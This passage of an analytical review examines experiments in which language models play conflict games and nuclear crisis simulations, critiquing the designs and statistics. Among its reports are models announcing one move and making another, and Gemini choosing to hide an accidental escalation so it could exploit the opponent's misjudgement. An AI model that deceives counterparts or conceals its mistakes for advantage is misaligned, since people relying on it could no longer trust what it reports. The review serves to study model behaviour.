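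Once the messages arrived, they could make little difference, because peace that survived round 1 nearly always lasted anyway. They are interesting mainly for how the models talk about peace. Sonnet wrote of partnership and mutual trust. GPT-5 proposed a rule that either side should announce an attack one round ahead, so that both could attack together and surprise would gain nothing. Nothing enforced this rule, and an agent that wanted to attack would have done better to ignore it. In another game, GPT-5 answered a cooperative proposal by announcing that it was attacking immediately.

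Giving the game a known end had by far the largest effect. Every game with a known end resulted in war, including all 20 played by Sonnet, which had been entirely peaceful at baseline. Deadlines also matter in much longer simulations. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 showed patience in open-ended scenarios but "proved vulnerable to deadline-driven nuclear gambles".

Sixty of the 80 wars in games with a known end began in round 1. Of the other 20, one began in round 2, one in round 10 and 18 in rounds 3 to 9. The average delay Chupilkin reports implies that those 18 began around round 8 on average, so a minority of agents held back until near the end. Sonnet played exactly 20 of these games and may account for all the later wars, but this is a guess because Chupilkin's counts pool the models.

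These results are hard to reconcile with GPT-5's behaviour in the prisoner's dilemma. GPT-5 went to war in 19 of its 20 baseline games in Chupilkin's study, nearly always immediately. In the ten-round prisoner's dilemmas that Pal and colleagues ran, it cooperated for nine rounds and defected only in the last. One possible reason for the difference is that an attack in Chupilkin's game carries no risk of retaliation. Another is that the game's rules don't make the players' goal clear.

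### What the ranking leaves out

Suppose the ranked outcomes are worth 4 points for attacking alone, 3 for peace, 2 for a mutual attack and 1 for being attacked. If each agent scores only once, based on how the game ends, attacking is the better choice. It earns 4 instead of 3 against an agent that stays peaceful, and 2 instead of 1 against one that attacks.

Now suppose that the game pays every round, and that each peaceful round has an 80% chance of leading to another. Lasting peace is then worth 3/(1 − 0.8) = 15 points. Let q be the chance that the other agent attacks in round 1, and assume that peace holds from then on if it doesn't. The two choices are worth:

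attack: 4(1 − q) + 2q = 4 − 2q

wait: 15(1 − q) + q = 15 − 14q

Waiting is better than striking first unless the agent puts the probability of an attack, q, above 11/12, or about 92%.

The result also depends on how many points each outcome is worth, which the ranking doesn't specify. If an agent that suffers an attack loses 100 points instead of gaining 1, waiting is better only while q is below about 10%. Chupilkin left out point values because any set would be arbitrary and might lead the models to do arithmetic. The ranking is enough if points are awarded only once, since attacking is then better under any values consistent with it. But if points add up over the rounds, an agent can't use the ranking alone to weigh many decent outcomes against one excellent one.

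The baseline prompt, which Chupilkin prints in an annex, fits both readings. It lists the four outcomes under the heading "Payoff intuition", with no indication of whether they count once or every round and no instruction to maximise anything. If anything, it suggests a single payoff, because the list compares the outcomes of one round. The only hint of repeated payoffs is that the game has several rounds.

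GPT-5 and Sonnet seem to have read the rules differently on whether payment comes once or every round. GPT-5 called attacking the "risk-dominant" choice, which in a game like this means the better bet against an opponent equally likely to attack or wait. That is true with one payment, by 3 points to 2, but false with a payment every round, because waiting is then worth 8. Sonnet wrote instead that defecting would sacrifice "an ongoing stream of second-best outcomes". The difference of 95 percentage points between the two models at baseline may therefore have less to do with aggression than with how each interpreted an ambiguity that one more sentence in the prompt would have resolved.

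Whether the game awards points once or every round also matters when the agents know which round is the last. Gemini's reasoning worked backwards from round 10 to the conclusion that attacking from the start was the only rational plan. That is correct if the game awards points only once. If it awards them every round, the argument already fails at round 9, because an attack there ends the game and forfeits the points from round 10. Both agents attack in round 10, for 2 points each, so holding back against a peaceful opponent in round 9 is worth 3 + 2 = 5 points, while attacking is worth 4. Two agents that expect each other to hold back can therefore do so for nine rounds and attack only in the tenth. (This doesn't work in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, where a strike in round 9 doesn't cancel round 10.) The models either assumed that points were awarded only once or applied a textbook argument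 without checking that it fitted the game.

The motive for a first strike also depends on whether the game is read as paying once or every round. If it pays once, an agent gains by attacking even when it has nothing to fear, so greed and fear lead to the same move. If it pays every round, lasting peace is worth more than any attack, and fear is the only good reason to strike, as with Schelling's householder and burglar. Chupilkin calls his game a security dilemma, a term that fits the second reading better. Swapping the top two outcomes in the ranking would make the test cleaner, because attacking a peaceful opponent would then be worse than peace, however often the game paid.

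### The agents' explanations

Every reply included a short explanation, which Chupilkin sorted by recurring phrases. The explanations changed with the rules in the direction that theory would suggest. At baseline, 27.9% were mainly about caution or striking first, such as avoiding the worst outcome, and 50.8% were about the value of cooperating when the end is unknown. With three players, caution rose to 34.4% and cooperation fell to 41.1%. Explicit backward induction rose from 1.2% at baseline to 27.3% when the end was known, and talk of trust and signalling rose from 5.1% to 14.0% in games with messages.

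The agents' explanations are less useful for understanding the attacks. A game with ten quiet rounds produces 20 explanations, whereas a game that ends in war in round 1 produces two. About 84% of the baseline explanations therefore come from the 28 games that stayed peaceful, although 52 games ended in war. The share classed as caution or pre-emption is about 186 explanations, but the games that ended in war contain only 106 explanations of any kind, so at least 80 of the cautious ones come from games in which nobody attacked. An agent can evidently write about the danger of an attack and then do nothing, so sorting explanations by phrase won't show why the agent attacked or waited.

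Chupilkin warns against treating the explanations as access to a stable state of mind, since the models generate them under experimental instructions. He values them as a systematic record of the considerations that the models raised. Another reason for caution is that his prompt asks for the action first, then the message, then the reasoning. Language models write from beginning to end, so a model that keeps to this order commits to a move before it writes the explanation. The explanation may then justify a choice already made, unless the model worked through the problem beforehand in hidden reasoning, as GPT-5 can.

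### Games in which the victim plays on

The victim of an attack can retaliate only if it survives, knows about the attack and has some means of hitting back. An incomplete search of the literature found no minimal game for language models that meets these conditions and also varies how many weapons remain or how much the victim knows about its attacker. Several games meet some of these requirements.

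The closest work is *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026), which tests Qwen 2.5, an older family of open models from Alibaba. In each of ten rounds, four players receive 20 tokens each and decide how many to put in a shared pot. Every token in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to each player. In one version, players can then punish each other, and each token spent on punishment takes three from its target. Punished players stay in the game and can punish others in the next round. Across six model sizes, the correlation between punishment received in one round and punishment given in the next was between −0.13 and 0.12. Teo infers from this that the models don't retaliate.

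The design probably couldn't have shown retaliation anyway. The prompt for the punishment decision, which Teo prints, lists what everyone put in the pot that round but not what punishment the player has received, so a model couldn't retaliate for punishment it didn't know about. Punishment was also anonymous, so even a model that knew it had been punished could only have guessed who did it. The script also recorded unreadable answers as zero punishment. Teo thinks this hardly affects the correlation, but random errors of that kind pull correlations towards zero.

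Some of the models punished the players who had contributed most. When people do this, researchers often explain it as free riders taking revenge on those who punished them. Teo rejects that explanation for the models because the pattern appears in round 1, before anyone has been punished. The models with 1.5 billion and 14 billion parameters did show the pattern in round 1, but the 7-billion model punished low contributors in that round and high contributors over the game as a whole, so its pattern developed later. Revenge still seems an unlikely cause, given what the prompt left out.

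Teo also varied the horizon and got very different results from Chupilkin's. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, contributed 1.8 to 3.3 more tokens to the pot when each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another than when the game had a known end. But when the prompt announced the final round, the model still contributed its usual amount at all but one of the randomness settings. The horizon did not affect smaller models' contributions. Striking in response to a known end may therefore be specific to larger or newer models.

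In a test from *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), the agent under attack does respond. Two firms choose how much to produce, and each firm's output lowers the price the other gets. The paper's formula implies that a firm producing x against a rival producing y earns x(15 − x − y), so their combined profit is highest when each produces 3.75. In round 6, the researchers set the rival's output to 5.625, and the language-model agent produced 5. They describe this as tit-for-tat, but a firm maximizing only that round's profit would also have exceeded 3.75, producing about 4.69. Only the remaining 0.31 hurt both the rival and the agent, and it cost the agent less than 1% of its profit.

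The agent's return to restraint is better evidence. In round 7, the researchers cut the rival's output to 2.5, and the agent went back to producing 3.75, although producing 6.25 would have earned it 19% more. At least in this one test, it gave up profit to restore mutual restraint. In the last round, it produced exactly the amount that maximised its own profit.

The closest match for weapons that run out is a duel in *Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction* (2025), which is a benchmark of reasoning, not a study of conflict. In each of eight turns, a player loads, scouts, shoots or defends. Bullets are limited, scouting reveals how many the opponent has, and a player who is hit stays in the game. In one transcript, the model comes to alternate between loading and shooting, while its opponent shoots when the model loads and vice versa.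 Each of the model's later shots therefore follows a hit on it, but a player that ignored the hits and only had to reload would produce the same sequence. A researcher could test for retaliation by holding the number of bullets constant and comparing turns with and without a hit.

In *Can LLM-Augmented autonomous agents cooperate?* (2024), a hit removes a player for five moves. The researchers recorded how often agents attacked and how often they hit, and found that agents instructed to be cooperative were reluctant to attack. These totals don't separate first strikes from replies, so they don't measure retaliation.

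In *Age of LLM*, Ricci (2026) combines limited weapons and secrecy in a full strategy game. Two models mine uranium for a bomb, and neither can see the other's stock. Fifteen models, among them GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, played 54 matches, and 85% of them ended in a nuclear victory. A lone launch wins the match outright, so here too the victim cannot retaliate. If both sides launch in the same turn, both lose. This is a weak deterrent because mutual destruction and ordinary defeat both score zero, so a model that expects an enemy launch loses nothing by launching as well. Ricci therefore attributes the pattern of lone launches largely to the rules, rather than to a failure of the models to understand deterrence. The conventional fighting before the launch is more promising for studying retaliation, because players lose tanks and aircraft and can still respond. Ricci has released the replays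 of all the matches, so anyone could compare how often a model attacks after losing a unit with how often it attacks otherwise.

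## Crisis simulations between models

In a crisis simulation, models play the leaders of rival states for many turns. A state that has been hit can usually hit back, which is impossible in the attack-or-wait games. The moves range from diplomatic protest to nuclear war, so the data can show escalation as well as retaliation. But the prompts are long and describe many events, which makes it hard to tell what a model is responding to.

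Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) ran an early crisis simulation between models in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. Eight nations, all played by the same model, chose from 27 actions on each of 14 simulated days, while a separate model described the consequences. The prompt told the players that their actions had real-world consequences and did not mention a simulation. All five models tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, showed some form of escalation, often suddenly. Most escalated even in a scenario that began without conflict, and in rare cases a nation used nuclear weapons. The researchers scored each simulation by the severity of its actions. This score rises whether a nation attacks unprovoked or in response to an attack, so it does not measure retaliation.

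Those models are now several generations old. The best-known recent simulation is in *AI Arms and Influence*, which Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, released in February 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each pair played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself.

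### One turn of Payne's game

The two states resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Alpha has 1,944 nuclear warheads and 16 army divisions, and its leader is a cautious young president. Beta has 347 warheads and 140 divisions, and its leader is a premier described in his profile as unpredictable, cunning and dramatic.

Each turn, a model picks one of 30 moves from an escalation ladder. The program gives each move a value, but the models see only names and descriptions, so they must work out the order of severity themselves. Eight concessions have negative values, down to −95 for complete surrender. Pulling all forces back to where they stood before the crisis is 0. Diplomatic, economic and conventional military pressure ranges from 3 to 100. At 125, a state announces that it is considering nuclear weapons, at 450 it makes a limited nuclear strike on a military target,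 and at 1000 it attacks the enemy's capital and cities.

Before moving, the model goes through three stages. In the reflection stage, it assesses the situation, judges whether the opponent's actions have matched its words, and rates its own ability to predict. In the forecast stage, it predicts the opponent's next move. In the decision stage, it publicly signals an intended move and privately chooses its actual move, which may be different. It must also explain why its move is above or below the one it expects from the opponent. Each stage receives the text of the earlier ones, so most of the reasoning comes before the move, whereas Chupilkin's prompt asked for the move first.

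The program reveals both moves together, only after both models have finished all three stages. The state with the more severe move gains territory in proportion to the difference in severity, and fighting wears down the forces on both sides. A territorial lead of 5 points wins the game outright.

Payne treats a gap between signal and action as deception. Claude's actions matched its signals 72% of the time, GPT-5.2's 75% and Gemini's 50%. Claude mostly did what it signalled at low levels of escalation, but when its move was worth more than 200, it went beyond its signal in 60 to 70% of cases. *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026), a summary for general readers, describes Claude signalling conventional action and then launching a surprise nuclear escalation.

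That signal probably couldn't have fooled anyone. According to the paper's step-by-step account of a turn, a model sees its opponent's signal only on the following turn, alongside the action. Another passage in the appendix contradicts this by calling the signals a channel of communication within the turn. If the signal and action arrive together, a false signal can't lull an opponent into a weaker move and can only affect how the opponent later judges the sender's character. Models often announced one thing and did another, but there is little sign that they gained from it.

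The models' record of earlier turns also matters for forgiveness. It includes the opponent's signals and actions from the last five turns. A separate list keeps any nuclear-level move that went far beyond the opponent's signal, and each entry fades by about 15% a turn. There is no such list for unexpected restraint, so a model that doesn't forgive in this game may be doing what the prompt makes easiest.

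### Where the 95% comes from

Press reports widely said that the models used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) gives this figure for signalling in its headline and for threats of nuclear strikes in its first sentence, but later quotes Payne giving the same figure for tactical use.

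At least one side reached the level of nuclear signalling in all 21 of the paper's games, and both sides did in 20 (95%). At least one side also made a move worth 450 or more, which the paper counts as tactical use, in 20 games (95%). The exception was GPT-5.2's game against itself, which lasted 40 turns without either side going above 125. *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) reports both 95% figures but gives the first as the share of games with signalling by at least one side, which was 100%.

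The figure for tactical use is probably too high because it counts every move of 450 or more, and the ladder places two threats, one to destroy major cities (850) and a final warning (950), above actual tactical strikes. Claude once defended the threat against cities as "staying below actual nuclear use". According to the appendix, a state made such a threat three times when the nuclear threshold had not been crossed. If those were three different games, and no strike followed in any of them, nuclear weapons were used in 17 of 21 games, or 81%. The totals also include moves that a random accident had pushed up the ladder, and the paper gives no count without them.

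A long game counts even if it contains only one strike. Claude reached 450 in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. The share of moves is far smaller. According to *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, the paper's chart shows that even the most aggressive model made such moves at most 11% of the time. The models used nuclear weapons in most games but on few turns, and only one of them ever chose an all-out attack on cities.

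### How opponents answered nuclear moves

The game continued for at least one more turn after 268 nuclear-level moves, which let Payne observe the opponent's response. The opponent de-escalated 25% of the time, but only 18% of the time after moves of 450 or more. An appendix gives what seems to be the second rate as 4 cases out of 28, or 14%. Since 18% would be 5 out of 28, the two figures may differ by a single case, and the drop from 25% to 18% would amount to only two cases out of 28.

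Retellings of the 25% figure also omit its context. Payne's summary applies it to the use of tactical weapons, and Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) applies it to cases where an enemy "used nuclear weapons". In the paper, the 268 moves start at 125, where a state has only announced that it is considering using nuclear weapons.

Payne concludes that nuclear moves typically set off counter-escalation, but the percentages can't establish that because they don't separate opponents that escalated from opponents that stayed at the same level. For example, of 285 conditional threats ("if you do this, I will do that"), 27% preceded a de-escalation, and the other 73% include both kinds of response.

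The study also doesn't report how often players step down after a conventional move, which is needed to judge whether nuclear moves provoke retaliation. If players step down about a quarter of the time whatever the other side does, nuclear moves neither raised nor lowered that rate. Players stepped down 25% of the time after nuclear moves and 27% after threats, which would fit a constant rate, though the two groups probably overlap a good deal.

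Even a clear rise after a nuclear hit would be hard to interpret, because of how the game awards territory. In simplified form, with a and b as the values of the two moves and k as a constant, one turn changes the balance by

k(a − b)

Raising a by 100 gains a state 100k of territory whether the opponent is protesting or bombing, so a player that wants only territory has as much reason to escalate before being hit as after. In the full game, a player's losses and remaining forces also affect this incentive, but escalating benefits a player in much the same way as defecting does in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma.

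### What the rules reward

No model chose any of the eight concessions in any game. The mildest move they made was a return to pre-crisis positions, which they chose 45 times, or 6.9% of all choices. Payne finds this puzzling and somewhat alarming. He suggests that training may teach models to escalate but not to give in, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

A simpler explanation is the scoring. Suppose the opponent launches a major conventional assault, worth 80 points. Returning to the start line leaves a gap of 80, while proposing a ceasefire, worth −15, leaves a gap of 95 and so loses more territory. The published rules don't require or encourage the opponent to accept the proposal. A model that understood this would never make a concession, even if it might be willing to make peace in a game where peace was possible.

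*Trigger-Happy AI?*, a blog post drafted with the help of chatbots, complains that nobody got points for being the peacemaker, which is true of the rules. A game ends when one side leads by 5, when one side surrenders, when both launch all-out nuclear attacks in the same turn, or when time runs out, in which case the side with more territory wins. Payne compares his game to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two restrained players do better than two aggressive ones, but in his game the balance stays the same whether both sides hold back or escalate equally. His appendix describes the contest as zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is always the other's loss. Destruction matters only because it weakens the forces available for later turns.

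One rule favours making the first nuclear strike. When the program awards territory, a state's threat to destroy cities counts as only 350 until that state has used a nuclear weapon, and as 850 afterwards. Against an opponent at 100, the threat therefore gives the state a lead of 250 points before nuclear use and 750 after it. Payne included the rule to preserve the distinction between threatening and acting, but it also gives a state that relies on threats a reason to use a nuclear weapon.

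In the history podcast *Do AIs Use Nukes 95% of the Time?*, Campo argues that the models faced stakes far beyond those of any real Cold War crisis, and that this explains their nuclear use better than bloodthirstiness does. His explanation fits some of the seven scenarios better than others. In the first-strike scenario, players read that hesitation means "total annihilation" and that success requires decisive nuclear action, so a model that strikes early is following its briefing. In the regime-survival scenario, defeat means the end of the government and the imprisonment or execution of its leaders, and players also read that "all options must be considered".

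The other five scenarios describe losses that a state could survive, so the game does not treat every defeat as annihilation. Allies may drift away, a rival may win the last accessible deposits of rare minerals, a declining power may lose its standing, or a disputed territory may change hands. But all seven scenarios emphasize the cost of losing or backing down, and none mentions any gain from a settlement.

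*AI Arms and Influence* anticipates a related objection, that the Cold War setting steered the models towards particular behaviour. Payne's best answer is that the same briefings produced very different games. In the scenario about alliances, Claude and Gemini escalated to threatening to destroy cities in a 16-turn game. GPT-5.2 and Claude escalated as far as a nuclear strike on a homeland military base, while two copies of GPT-5.2 never went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. Each of these was a single game, but they show that the rules did not force every model to escalate.

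That doesn't rule out a push in the same direction on all of them. Measuring that push would require a version of the game in which both sides could gain from peace, with everything else unchanged. Other games can turn out more peacefully. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026), AI players in the first version of a wargame about a border dispute between two nuclear powers staged nuclear demonstrations but avoided war.

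Payne's other answer is that each model played both Alpha and Beta and kept its own style in either role. The transcripts show more influence from the roles than this suggests. He credits Gemini with a "madman" strategy of deliberate unpredictability, citing as one example a leader's boast that an unpredictable reputation will "keep them guessing". The footnote attributes that line to Claude, which was playing Beta, whose profile describes him as unpredictable. Later in the same game, Claude justified its nuclear posturing by saying that weakness would signal "terminal decline" and invite challenges worldwide. The briefing for a declining power warns of terminal decline and emboldened challengers in nearly the same words. Such passages are weak evidence of a model's own motives, since the model may be doing little more than repeating its prompt.

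### Deadlines

Nine games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns, which the models knew about. The other twelve ended after 12, 15 or 20 turns, depending on the scenario. The win counts in the table exclude games between copies of the same model. The average moves are values on the ladder.

| | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Average move without | Average move with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
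| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 187 | 198 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 78 | 200 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 183 | 180 |

With a deadline, GPT-5.2's win rate rose from 0% to 75%, while Claude's fell from 100% to 33%. These percentages come from very few games. If GPT-5.2's six wins had been distributed at random among its twelve games, there would be about a 3% chance that all six were in games with a deadline. The chance of Claude's perfect record without deadlines, calculated the same way, is also about 3%. The two results are not independent, because Claude and GPT-5.2 played each other six times. Claude won all three of those games without a deadline and lost all three with one.

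How the models played is more informative than who won. GPT-5.2's average move more than doubled in severity, and it reached 450 eight times out of eight, up from one in six, counting both sides of its game against itself. Claude played almost the same way in both conditions, so the deadline-driven nuclear gambles that Payne says Claude is vulnerable to were mainly its opponent's. In one game, Claude led by 3.98 points on turn 11 of 12 and interpreted GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened to destroy Claude's cities and won outright.

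On turn 15 of the contest over minerals, GPT-5.2 wrote that there was "no future turn to recover" and that the alternative to nuclear use was certain defeat. It then made a limited nuclear strike and won. Theory predicts something like this reasoning from a player that is running out of options. The strike was an escalation, but GPT-5.2's explanation concerned territory and time, not anything the opponent had done to it.

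A known end can't be the whole cause, because the games without deadlines also had one, at turn 40. On turn 40 of one game, Claude signalled that it would move nuclear weapons forward and then threatened to destroy cities, 675 points above its signal. GPT-5.2 was behind on territory when it reached turn 40 in a game against Gemini, but it wrote that it wanted to recover while avoiding "actual nuclear employment". The last turn alone was apparently not enough to make it use nuclear weapons. The deadline scenario about minerals states that whoever holds less territory at the end loses everything, which may have made the difference.

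The comparison is also confounded, as Payne acknowledges in a footnote, because the games with deadlines used different scenarios from those without. Both scenarios that threaten the survival of a state or government had deadlines, so GPT-5.2 may have been reacting to the stakes rather than the deadline. Two pieces of evidence favour the deadline explanation. GPT-5.2 also reached the nuclear level in the contest over minerals and the standoff over territory, where defeat was survivable, and it won all four of those games. Payne mentions that GPT-5.2 held back in earlier rounds of the first-strike scenario, when the program did not enforce the deadline, even though it was told in the briefing that survival depended on striking first. He does not say how many such games there were.

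Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's restraint comes from training on human ratings, which rewards answers that people find helpful and harmless. On this view, the training sets a high threshold for escalation, which the model can still cross when defeat is near. He notes that no one outside OpenAI can prove the cause. This kind of training is standard for commercial chatbots, so it does not alone explain why GPT-5.2 was much more restrained than Claude in games without deadlines.

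Gemini launched the study's only deliberate all-out nuclear attack, against GPT-5.2, on turn 4 of 15 in the first-strike scenario. The attack had little to do with running out of time. Gemini wrote that its chance to pre-empt was closing, and that the other side had issued a final nuclear warning three turns in a row while stepping up its nuclear use. It was therefore acting partly out of fear and partly in response to nuclear attacks that had already happened. Gemini was also the model most inclined to expect the worst. Its forecasts averaged 55 points above what opponents actually did, while GPT-5.2's averaged 43 points below. This case fits Schelling's frightened householder better than anything in the attack-or-wait games, although most of the fear came from the briefing.

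Last-minute gambles also depend on a player knowing that it is about to lose. In Payne's game, both sides can see the territorial balance every turn. In Ricci's *Age of LLM*, no losing player launched pre-emptively, but neither side can see the other's uranium, so a losing player may not realise that its last chance has come. Hidden stocks also largely explain why Ricci saw no mutual destruction. A lone launch ends the match, so both sides can be destroyed only if they happen to launch in the same turn without knowing each other's plans. The absence of mutual destruction therefore doesn't show that either side was deterred.

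### Accidents

Payne added random accidents to imitate technical failures and disobeyed orders. Whenever a model chooses a move of 125 or more, the program may replace it with one that is one to three rungs higher. The probability rises with the model's own rating of the risk of miscalculation, from 5% for low to 10% for medium and 15% for high. The program tells only the side that had the accident, so the opponent sees a more severe move without an explanation.

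There were 46 accidents, in 18 of the 21 games. At most about 310 moves can have been at the nuclear level, so at least 15% of those moves went wrong, which is the top of the stated range. Every accident raised a state's level of escalation. As *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* points out, this biases the totals towards aggression, and accidents caused two of the study's three all-out nuclear attacks.

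GPT-5.2 had chosen a less severe action in both of those cases. In one game, it chose a final nuclear warning, and in the other, a series of tactical strikes that it described as strictly limited to military targets. The program turned both into attacks on the enemy's capital and cities, and the games ended before the opponent could respond. The paper counts both attacks in its table of nuclear use and at one point describes GPT-5.2 as "willing" to escalate that far, although it later makes clear that the model never chose to.

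On the decisive turn of one of these games, GPT-5.2 both signalled and chose tactical strikes worth 725, so its signal was honest. The accident created the gap between the signal and what happened. Yet Payne also presents the game as a case of cunning, in which GPT-5.2 built up a reputation for restraint over 18 turns and then exploited it.

After an accident, the model responsible was prompted to consider revealing it, but no model ever told its opponent that a move had been unintended. Some saw an advantage in keeping quiet. After one accident, Gemini wrote that Beta probably now overestimated its recklessness, and that it would use this impression to secure its territorial gains. Even if a model had admitted to an accident, its opponent would have had difficulty verifying the claim.

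Opponents took the accidents for deliberate aggression. Payne calls this the fundamental attribution error, the human habit of blaming other people's behaviour on their character when circumstances are responsible. He quotes two examples, comments by GPT-5.2 and Gemini on Claude after one of its accidents. But Claude is the opponent most reasonably suspected of intent. It exceeded its signals in at least 60% of its moves above 200, and accidents can account for at most 15 percentage points of that, so at least three-quarters of those excesses were deliberate.

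The prompt also encouraged the mistake. If an accident raised a state's action far enough above its signal, the move was added to the long-lasting list in the opponent's memory, under a heading that calls the entries "significant past deceptions". The opponent was therefore wrongly told that the accident was deliberate. In Akata and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 forgave a defection after reading that the other player sometimes makes mistakes. Payne's models were given the opposite cue, so their failure to allow for accidents is not good evidence that they couldn't.

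The accidents are the best test of retaliation in Payne's data, although he did not use them this way, because the program picks at random which moves to make harsher. Suppose that in 100 turns a model moves nuclear weapons forward and rates the risk of miscalculation as high. In about 15, the opponent sees a harsher move, perhaps a nuclear test or a strike, and in the other 85 it sees the move the model chose. The two groups differ only by chance, so if opponents hit harder on the next turn in the first group, the harsher move caused it. Some of that effect would come from the lost territory and not from the hit itself, and accidents that ended a game could not be counted. Payne has put the full results online, and about 40 usable accidents should be enough for a rough estimate.

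## How models compare with human players

A high strike rate may be due to the game rather than the player. In the pooled human studies that Affonso cites, people playing a single round of the prisoner's dilemma hold back about 37% of the time and strike the other 63%. A model that strikes in 60% of such games therefore strikes about as often as people do, but the same rate would be alarming in a game where people almost never strike.

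Affonso's last-round figures allow a better comparison of models with people, because both sides come from repeated games with a known end. People typically hold back in 10 to 20% of last rounds. Claude Opus 4.6 holds back in 57%, so it strikes about half as often as people do. Gemini 3 Pro always strikes in the last round, which is closer to what people do. Affonso also compares the 37% rate of restraint among people in single-round games with models' rates in repeated games, which run from 1.5% to 71.5%, and places people near the middle. This comparison overstates the models' restraint relative to people's, because repetition gives players a reason to hold back that a single round doesn't.

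### GPT-5.2 against people

The most useful comparison with a recent model puts people and the model in the same games. For *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) paid 234 people at two British universities to play repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Of these, 180 knowingly played against GPT-5.2, and the other 54 played against each other. Everyone played seven games, and each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another. Players earned 30 points each if both held back and 17 each if both struck. If only one struck, the striker earned 37 and the other player nothing.

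Some players could chat with their opponent, but the table covers only the 54 people who played GPT-5.2 without chat. Its last three rows give the estimated share of players who followed each simple rule, allowing for mistakes.

| | People | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Struck in the opening round (%) | 35–50 | 0–2 |
| Struck first, in games where restraint broke down (%) | 99.6 | 0.4 |
| Always strike (%) | 40 | 0 |
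| Tit-for-tat (%) | 9 | 90 |
| Grim trigger (%) | 40 | 8 |

Restraint broke down in about 243 of these 378 games, and GPT-5.2 struck first in one of them. In Payne's crisis simulation, GPT-5.2 reached the level he counts as nuclear use in 64% of its games. The two games differ in nearly everything, but the contrast shows that we can learn little about a model from its strike rate without knowing the game's rules.

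GPT-5.2 almost always struck back. It continued for 2.4 rounds on average, and in roughly 60% of cases it continued until the game ended. People struck back in 32 to 72% of cases, for 0.5 to 1.5 rounds. Anwar and Georgalos conclude that people are far more forgiving, and they compare the model to GPT-4, which never forgave a single betrayal in Akata and colleagues' experiment.

The paper's own estimates favour tit-for-tat over grim trigger by 90% to 8%, but they should have favoured grim trigger if GPT-5.2 had held grudges. Like grim trigger, tit-for-tat keeps striking until the end of the game if its opponent never stops, and about 40% of the people played as if they would never stop. The estimate for grim trigger rises to 43% in the games with a chat beforehand, but only about 16% of rounds in those games came after any strike, which leaves little evidence for telling the two rules apart.

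A different problem with the human figures is that they could overstate how forgiving people are after an unprovoked strike without chat. In games without chat, the model struck first against people only once, so nearly every hit they took came after they had already struck the model. The rates for people must therefore come mostly from these provoked hits or from games with chat, and people could be more forgiving in either case.

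A single conversation before the game raised people's restraint from 49% to 84%, while the model opened peacefully with or without it. Anwar and Georgalos also report that participants kept their promises to cooperate but carried out only about half of their threats to punish. Most of these threats came from GPT-5.2. In the games with chat before every round, people made about 14 threats, and the researchers checked 108, so at least 94 of those were the model's. It carried out between 43% and 57% of them. The next conversation may have given the other player a chance to make peace before a threat was carried out, since punishment was generally shorter when players could keep talking.

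People also play differently depending on whom they think they are playing. With chat before every round, the most common strategy against another person was tit-for-tat, at 40%. Against the model it was unconditional restraint, also at 40%, and tit-for-tat did not appear at all. Anwar and Georgalos did not have two people play without chat, so their data don't show how people would punish each other in the version where the model's retaliation is clearest.

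### Opponents that strike at random

Older models sometimes looked gentler than people. In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) had Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 play 100-round prisoner's dilemmas against programs that struck at random, each with a fixed probability. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 seldom struck, even in retaliation, when the opponent struck in fewer than 30% of rounds. Llama 3 was cooperative only when the opponent never struck.

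Random opponents are good for measuring retaliation because they don't react to the model. Fontana and colleagues measure how often a model strikes right after an unprovoked hit and how often it strikes after restraint. Subtracting the second rate from the first gives nearly the same measure of retaliation used for the other games here.

Random opponents are less suitable for comparing models with people. Their moves don't depend on what the other player does, so restraint only loses points. With the usual payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, restraint against an opponent that strikes 30% of the time earns 2.1 points a round, and striking earns 3.8. The human results come from earlier experiments, in which people mostly played each other and could gain by building trust. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 may have been nicer than people, or they may have been slower to detect that restraint gained them nothing. Fontana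 and colleagues tested the models on the rules and the record of play, and most answers were 80 to 100% accurate, but a model can answer such questions correctly and still misjudge its opponent.

Newer small models don't reliably reproduce human play either. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compares five open models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, with people in repeated games. All five cooperated at different rates than people did, whether they kept the same partner or changed partners.

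Retaliation by costly punishment is harder to compare between models and people. In Teo's shared-pot game, the prompts didn't tell the models about punishment they had received, and the punishment a model received was almost unrelated to the punishment it sent in the next round. Teo doesn't report this correlation for human players, so the results can't show whether people retaliate more than models.

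Teo gives human figures for the effect of punishment. When players can punish, people's contributions in the final round rise by about 12 of their 20 tokens, while the models' fell by between 0.25 and 2.32. The printed prompts suggest that this gap may not come from how models respond to threats, since none of the prompts for the contribution decision mentions that punishment exists. People contribute more partly because they expect punishment if they don't, and that threat can't deter a model that hasn't been told about it.

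### Experts and simulated teams

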